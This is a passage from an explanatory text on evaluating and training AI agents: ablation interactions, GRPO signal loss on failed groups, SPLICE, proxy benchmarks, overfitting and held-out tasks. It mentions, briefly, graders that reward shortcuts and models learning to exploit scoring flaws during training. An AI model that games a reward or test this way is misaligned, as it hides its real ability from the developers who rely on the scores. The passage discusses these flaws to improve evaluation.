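Building the siblings is also hard. In 1,451 attempts to build a test, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates because the reference solution failed or an agent that did nothing passed. A model reviewer then rejected another 638, most often because the grader would have rewarded a shortcut. Without the reviewer, many of the apparent recurrences and recoveries could have come from faulty tests.

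### When the effects do not add up

The effect of adding or removing a capability depends on what else the agent has. If a question requires both a document and a search tool, giving an agent only one of them won't help, but taking either one away from an agent that has both will make it fail. *Co-Sight Harness* (2026), a study of business agents, therefore adds components one at a time to a simple baseline and also removes them one at a time from the full system.

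The order in which components are removed also matters. On DUDA-Bench, removing the ability to run code cut Qwen3.8-Max's score from 28.5% to 13.7%. Then also disabling the component that selects written guidance for each task lowered it only to 12.4%. The guidance might matter more to an agent that can still run code. Removing the specialised tools reduced the score to zero, but the agent also got its data through those tools, so this result is weak evidence about its reasoning.

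To measure an interaction between two changes, the evaluator has to run all four combinations:

interaction = score with both − score with A only − score with B only + score with neither

If an agent passes 10% of episodes with neither change, 20% with change A, 30% with change B and 70% with both, A alone adds 10 points and B alone adds 20, but together they add 60. The interaction is the extra 30 points. Testing every combination of five changes would take 1,600 episodes (32 combinations at 50 episodes each), so evaluators usually test only the pairs they suspect of interacting. *Causal Agent Replay* instead divides the credit using *Shapley values*, which average each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be corrected. If an episode succeeds only when two mistakes are both corrected, each correction gets half the credit, although neither would help on its own.

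Interactions can also change which problem looks most important. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* ranked several design choices by the size of their effect, with 1 as the largest. When the model Step-3.7-Flash could check its answers against the reference, the choice of reasoning method mattered less relative to the other choices, and its average rank went from 2.33 to 3.33. For a Qwen model, it mattered slightly more, going from 2.33 to 2.00.

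Removing one demand from a task can add another. Wang, Li and colleagues gave models a full description of the environment so that they no longer had to search for objects. Qwen2.5-72B's success rose from 56.4% to 84.0% on tasks that needed a tool, but fell from 65.4% to 42.5% on tasks where it had to notice that an object was too heavy for one agent. The researchers attribute the fall to the full description, which they say buried the important fact among irrelevant ones. Because the change also gave the model more to ignore, neither result measures only its ability to search.

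The environments that are easiest to control are often the least realistic. In MultiNet v2.0, treating a gate like a door always fails, but relying on convention is usually sensible on the web, because a familiar-looking button does what users expect on most websites. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the collaboration gap is wider in real work than in mazes, but it could be narrower when agents share a file or a database and don't have to describe everything in words. An evaluator who finds a cause in a maze can check whether it applies to a real task by making the same change there. For example, they could tell a web agent what an unfamiliar button does and see whether it completes more orders.

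## Using the results to choose and improve models

If a web agent completes more orders once someone explains an unfamiliar button, its developer can put the explanation in the prompt, train the model to experiment with buttons, or switch to a model that already does. The evaluation has to provide different information for each of these options.

*Choosing a model* requires a ranking that holds for the buyer's own tasks, harness and budget. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) warns that tests made for researchers can mislead buyers, and gives NovelQA as an example. NovelQA gives a model a whole novel and asks all the questions about it at once. Real readers ask one question at a time, and the model has to process the novel again for each. A system that looks up relevant passages was about as accurate as one that reads the whole novel. The lookup system cost half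 as much under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions came separately.

A buyer who can't afford to test every combination of model and harness can estimate some of the results. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) uses Bulut's formula without the pair term to predict how a new pairing will perform, based on how its model and harness each did in other pairings. On coding tasks, the predictions beat a baseline that used only each task's average success rate. This version of the formula assumes that no model suits one harness better than another, so the predictions are safer for making a shortlist than for the final choice.

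A developer *changing a prompt or harness* needs to compare the old and new versions on the same tasks, in enough detail to show which failures went away. The developer should repeat the comparison for every model that will use the change, since a prompt that helps one model can hurt another. The comparison should also hold cost constant. Kapoor and colleagues compared three elaborate coding agents with a simple loop that called GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until its program passed the example tests. On 164 short Python problems, the best of the elaborate agents was not significantly more accurate than the loop, and one of them cost over 50 times as much. They acknowledge that elaborate designs may help more on harder tasks.

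*Training* requires a score that differs between one model's attempts at the same task.

### Why a score near zero cannot guide training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the algorithm makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. A common method for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes a group of attempts at each task and gives attempt *i* an *advantage*:

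*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight succeed, but then the model has little left to learn from that task.

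If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

| Success rate | Mixed groups | Attempts needed per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | About 1,000 |
| 1% | 8% | About 100 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 30% | 94% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 99% | 8.1 |

A hundred attempts is a lot for an agent because each attempt can take many turns. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 84 turns per attempt on the programming tasks that Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used to train small models in *When Every Rollout Fails*.

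An average success rate can make training look more promising than it is. Before training, Hou and colleagues' other model, Qwen3-8B, solved about 11% of 3,200 programming tasks. If it had solved every task 11% of the time, about 60% of its groups would have been mixed. But it solved 342 tasks almost every time and the other 2,858 less than 1% of the time, so fewer than 3% of groups would be mixed at those rates. The true share was probably higher, because developers usually make attempts more varied during training. An evaluator who wants to know whether training can work should still report the success rate for each task.

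Groups without a signal also weaken the rest of the update when the algorithm averages over all attempts. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), about 40% of the attempts in each batch had zero advantage, which shrinks the update by the same share. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between performance and the share of problems with no correct attempt. This doesn't prove that groups without a signal held the models back, since a better model will have fewer problems that it always fails.

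Attempts that all score zero may have failed for different reasons. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failures on one programming problem. Four attempts reached the text limit without running any code, and a fifth reached it after one failed call. The other three used all their turns on a wrong method. GRPO treats these failures alike, but a developer who read them might address the text limit first.

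### Easier tasks, partial credit and imitation

The simplest remedy is to start with easier tasks, which the model sometimes solves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead keeps the hard problems but gives the model the first part of a correct solution, and adjusts the length of that part until about half the attempts succeed. Half is the best target because, without division by the standard deviation, the positive advantages in a group with *k* successes out of *G* attempts add up to *k*(1 − *k*/*G*), which is largest when *k* is half of *G*. In a group of eight, the sum is 2 with four successes and 0.875 with one.

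With help, the model may practise finishing tasks from positions it would never reach alone, so the developer has to reduce the help over time and test without it. Easier tasks may also leave out the skill the model lacks. For example, practice on AgentFloor's two-tool chains would not require a model to choose its next action based on what it has just found.

*Graded reward* gives credit for milestones, so two failed attempts can earn different scores. It doesn't help if all eight attempts stop at the same milestone. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a trivial difference in partial credit can also change the model as much as a real success. If seven attempts earn 0.25 and the eighth earns 0.30, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to finish the task. Any shortcut in the scoring does more harm in training than in evaluation, because the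 model will learn to take it.

The third remedy is *imitation*, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce successful trajectories, often those of a stronger model. Hou and colleagues compared it with GRPO on SWE-bench Verified and on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research agents. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, programming | Qwen3-8B, research | Qwen3.5-9B, programming | Qwen3.5-9B, research |
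|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 16.4% | 53.2% | 42.5% |
| GRPO | 15.9% | 20.2% | 58.4% | 46.2% |
| Imitation | 21.5% | 24.2% | 57.9% | 48.2% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 24.4% | 26.7% | 59.9% | 49.4% |
| SPLICE | 25.7% | 29.3% | 61.2% | 50.7% |

Imitation helped the weaker model much more than GRPO did. On programming, the two methods did about equally well for the stronger model, which already solved half the tasks. The "untrained" Qwen3-8B had already learned the tool format by imitating a small set of trajectories.

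SPLICE, Hou and colleagues' own method, uses imitation only where GRPO has no signal. When all eight attempts at a task fail, a stronger model reads one of them with the grader's feedback, picks a point before the attempt went wrong, and writes three short alternative continuations from there. The weaker model then tries to finish the task three times from the end of each continuation. It learns only from continuations that led to at least one success, with more weight on those that succeeded more often. In one example, the three continuations led to zero, one and three successes, and got weights of 0, 0.12 and 0.88.

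SPLICE beat imitation followed by GRPO by 1.3 to 2.6 points. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, since scores from repeated training runs had standard deviations of up to 1.7 points.

The study also gives some evidence that imitating long stretches of a stronger model's work makes training less effective. In a rival method, the stronger model wrote complete solutions to the failed tasks. It succeeded in 55% of its tries, compared with 31% for SPLICE. But after training, the weaker model solved 15.9% of the tasks it had originally failed, compared with 18.9% after SPLICE and 8.1% after GRPO alone. In another test, the stronger model finished the task itself after each short segment. Training on those endings as well as the segments lowered the SWE-bench Verified score from 26.2% to 22.3%. Hou and colleagues suggest that long trajectories from the stronger model teach the weaker one to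 act in situations it would not reach on its own.

When SPLICE picked the starting point at random, the model still scored 24.4%, compared with 25.7% when the stronger model chose it. Knowing roughly where an attempt went wrong may therefore be good enough for this kind of training.

### Training on dialogue games

The clembench games can supply rewards as well as scores. In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on seven of the games, including Taboo and three versions of Wordle. They tested it on new instances of those games, with new target words for example, and on eight games it had not trained on, such as Codenames and a text adventure.

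One study tried three kinds of training. In imitation learning, the model learned from successful episodes by many other models. Preference learning used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of good and bad examples and makes the good one more likely. One version paired whole dialogues and the other paired single turns, and both started from the model trained by imitation. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model played each game instance eight times, and its reward was the game's quality score.

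| Training | New instances | Unseen games | General questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 76.9 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 67.3 |
| Imitation, then DPO on dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 68.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO on turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 70.8 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 76.7 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 75.8 |

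The first two columns show clembench scores, which are the played rate multiplied by quality. "General questions" combines MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and the last column shows IFEval scores.

Imitation doubled the model's score on the games it was trained on, but didn't help with new games and lowered its score on general questions by 12 points. GRPO raised the score on unseen games by 9.3 points and left the model's other skills almost unchanged. Horst and colleagues conclude that learning by playing generalises better than imitation.

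On the trained games, GRPO raised the quality part of the score from 33 to 43, while the played rate fell slightly. On the unseen games, it raised the played rate from 54.5% to 67.4% and quality from 45 to 50. The higher played rate alone would have raised the score by 5.8 points, so more than half the gain on these games came from completing more episodes. The model may have learned to follow a game's rules more reliably rather than to play much better.

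Imitation did generalise for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, raising its score on unseen games from 47.4 to 54.4, but its score on general questions again fell sharply, from 60.6 to 44.9. Horst and colleagues lacked the resources to run GRPO on that model. It is unclear why GRPO after imitation removed most of the 8B model's gain on the trained games, when it added 1.2 to 2.9 points in all four of Hou and colleagues' comparisons.

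Horst and colleagues' main stated assumption is that the model can already follow instructions well enough to play. Llama-3.1-8B completed more than half of its episodes before training. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, and the four models that aborted every Taboo game in 2023 would probably have produced no such differences.

### Cheaper tests for models that cannot act yet

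A developer may want to know whether a model will make a good agent long before it can act as one. A *base model* has learned to predict text, in the first and most expensive stage of training, but has not yet learned to follow instructions, so it would score near zero in almost any interactive environment. A *proxy evaluation* predicts the interactive score from a cheaper or easier test.

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from successful trajectories. The model sees a task and the first steps of a solution, then either chooses the next step of the plan from several options or writes the next command. The right answer comes from the trajectory. The wrong options may be later steps, or versions of the right answer that a language model has deliberately made wrong, for example by leaving out a step. The test has about 6,000 questions on software engineering and web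 research.

Qin and colleagues gave the test to 14 base models, from Qwen3-1.7B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and compared the results with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the finished versions of some of these models. The correlation was positive and much stronger than for general tests of knowledge, mathematics or short programs. Six models that scored within two points of each other on MMLU, one of those general tests, were spread across 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

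Qin and colleagues had no widely accepted test of research agents, so they also checked the research questions against SWE-bench Verified. That correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well the questions predict research performance. A proxy can also have its own floor effects and format problems. On questions about which piece of code contains a bug, the 14 models scored 22% to 34%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. GLM-4.5, whose finished version is among the best on SWE-bench Verified, scored zero at writing the next command when fixing bugs. Qwen3-1.7B scored 18% on the same task, so GLM-4.5's zero probably reflects a formatting problem.

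Qin and colleagues also infer that agent skills need a minimum model size, because Qwen3-1.7B averaged 24% on the software questions and Qwen3-4B averaged 39%. But two other models with about 3 billion parameters scored no better than the 1.7B model, so training data may matter as much as size. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) supports this. It describes a 2-billion-parameter model that saw 200 billion tokens of agent trajectories in its first stage of training and did better on agent tests than other models of its size.

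*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) starts with about 60,000 existing questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks and selects the 100 that best predict models' scores on an agent benchmark. The method favours questions on which models' results correlate with their agent scores, and questions that capture the main differences between models. A regression then predicts a new model's agent score from its answers. To test the method, the researchers left out each of 14 models in turn, selected the questions using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

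| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistance) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

A full run of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $595 at the study's prices, and the 100 questions cost less than 1% of that. The small error on SWE-bench Verified is less impressive than it looks, because the rank correlation is weakest there. If models' scores are close together, even a crude guess will be off by only a few points.

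PACE seems to contradict Qin and colleagues' finding that general benchmarks predict agent scores poorly. One explanation is that once most models do well on a benchmark, its total score hides the results on its most informative questions. PACE also took both sets of scores from finished models, while Qin and colleagues had to compare base models' scores with those of their later versions. All 14 of PACE's models were capable agents, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so its accuracy for weak or unfinished models is unknown. Song and colleagues say the method needs regular updates with models similar to those whose scores it has to predict.

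### When a proxy becomes the target

A proxy predicts well only as long as developers don't change its relationship with the real task. Of the 100 questions PACE uses to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 involve images, many of them visual puzzles, although the real task is to repair code from a written description. These questions happen to separate strong models from weaker ones. A developer who trained a model on visual puzzles could raise its predicted score without making it better at repairing code.

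APTBench is closer to the real task, but its wrong answers follow patterns, such as missing or reordered steps. Qin and colleagues suggest also using their method to generate training data. A model trained on many such questions might learn to recognise these flaws without being able to write or carry out a good plan, and its score would then be a weaker predictor of how well it will perform as an agent.

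A proxy loses some of its predictive value even when no model is trained on it. Suppose a developer has many versions of a model, and their proxy scores have a linear correlation of 0.8 with their true agent scores. If the version with the best proxy score is 2 standard deviations above average on the proxy, its expected true score is only 1.6 standard deviations above average. The developer can use the proxy to discard poor versions, then run the interactive test on the few that remain. If a later version improves on the proxy but not on the interactive test, the proxy no longer predicts agent performance for that kind of change.

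### Overfitting and held-out tasks

The interactive benchmark can become a target in the same way. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a harness on 100 tasks, and each version has a 50% chance of passing each task. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, but it would average 50% on new tasks. The developer therefore needs one set of tasks for comparing versions and another, *held-out* set for measuring the chosen one. If the developer keeps using the held-out set to choose between versions, that set becomes part of development too.

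Agent developers can also write knowledge of the test into their code. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent with a stored list of answers could score 100% on many benchmarks. A subtler case is STeP, which contained hand-written procedures for WebArena's own tasks. It led the WebArena leaderboard in 2024 with 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next agent. To open a user's profile on the forum, for example, it added a fixed ending to the web address, a method that would fail if the site changed its addresses. This design was reasonable for STeP's stated purpose of automating tasks known in advance. But a company that chose it from the leaderboard to handle unfamiliar websites would probably have been disappointed.

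What a benchmark should hold out depends on what the agent is supposed to handle. Kapoor and colleagues distinguished four levels of generality and checked whether 17 benchmarks had a held-out set suited to their level. They also gave credit for sets that developers had only announced.

| What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Suitable benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New examples | 1 of 1 |
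| One task as conditions change | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no held-out set of any kind and no plan for one. The count is from 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level a benchmark's developers had in mind. They also recommend keeping held-out tasks secret, since a published set soon ends up in training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separating training and test data by environment as well as by task.

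In Playpen, imitation was clearly the best method on new instances of the trained games, but it was slightly worse than no training on unseen games. Imitation is therefore a reasonable choice for an agent that only needs to play a single fixed game, but GRPO is the better choice for an agent that needs to play better in general.

### Ranking agents by how well they carry over

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, want leaderboards to measure how well their own rankings predict rankings under new conditions. They work on agents for industrial maintenance and propose three tests, from the mildest change to the strongest:

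- rank the agents on some of the tasks and check the order on the rest
- rank them on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and check the order on another, such as hydraulic pumps
- reword the requests, rename the machines, shift the dates or add irrelevant details, and check whether the order changes

They also propose a score for each agent:

*PV* = *α* × average score − *β* × variation in rank across conditions − *γ* × spread of scores across tasks

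The spread is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. It is a poor choice for pass-or-fail tasks. An agent that passes 70% of them has a spread of 1, while agents that pass 80% or 10% have a spread of 0. The formula could therefore reward an agent for failing consistently. Patel and colleagues have not settled on the formula or estimated its weights.

Patel and colleagues' best evidence that rankings fail to carry over comes from a competition with 149 teams, which ranked entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning contest and −0.13 across 13 teams in the execution contest. With only 13 teams, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat it as only suggestive. Rankings in the planning contest are less precise because many teams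 tied on the public tasks. Patel and colleagues also cite an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

Other cited results show that scores fall under new conditions. In one maintenance benchmark, the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors, and vaguer requests lowered the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. Lower scores don't necessarily change how agents rank, however. If every agent lost the same amount, the ranking would still be a good guide to which one to buy.

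Nobody has yet tested whether this score is better than the average for choosing agents. Patel and colleagues have designed the experiment but not run it, and they say in advance what would count against them. One condition is that the correlation between old and new rankings must be below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests. This is too easy to meet, because noise alone lowers correlations. If two sets of tasks each have a reliability of 0.8, the scores on them will correlate at only about 0.8 even when the conditions are identical. The experiment should therefore also measure how well the rankings agree under identical conditions.

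A company can try the idea on a small scale without the formula. It can rank its shortlisted agents on a set of its own tasks, then rank them again on reworded versions of those tasks and on a kind of request that the first set left out. Running the original set several times shows how much the ranking changes by chance.
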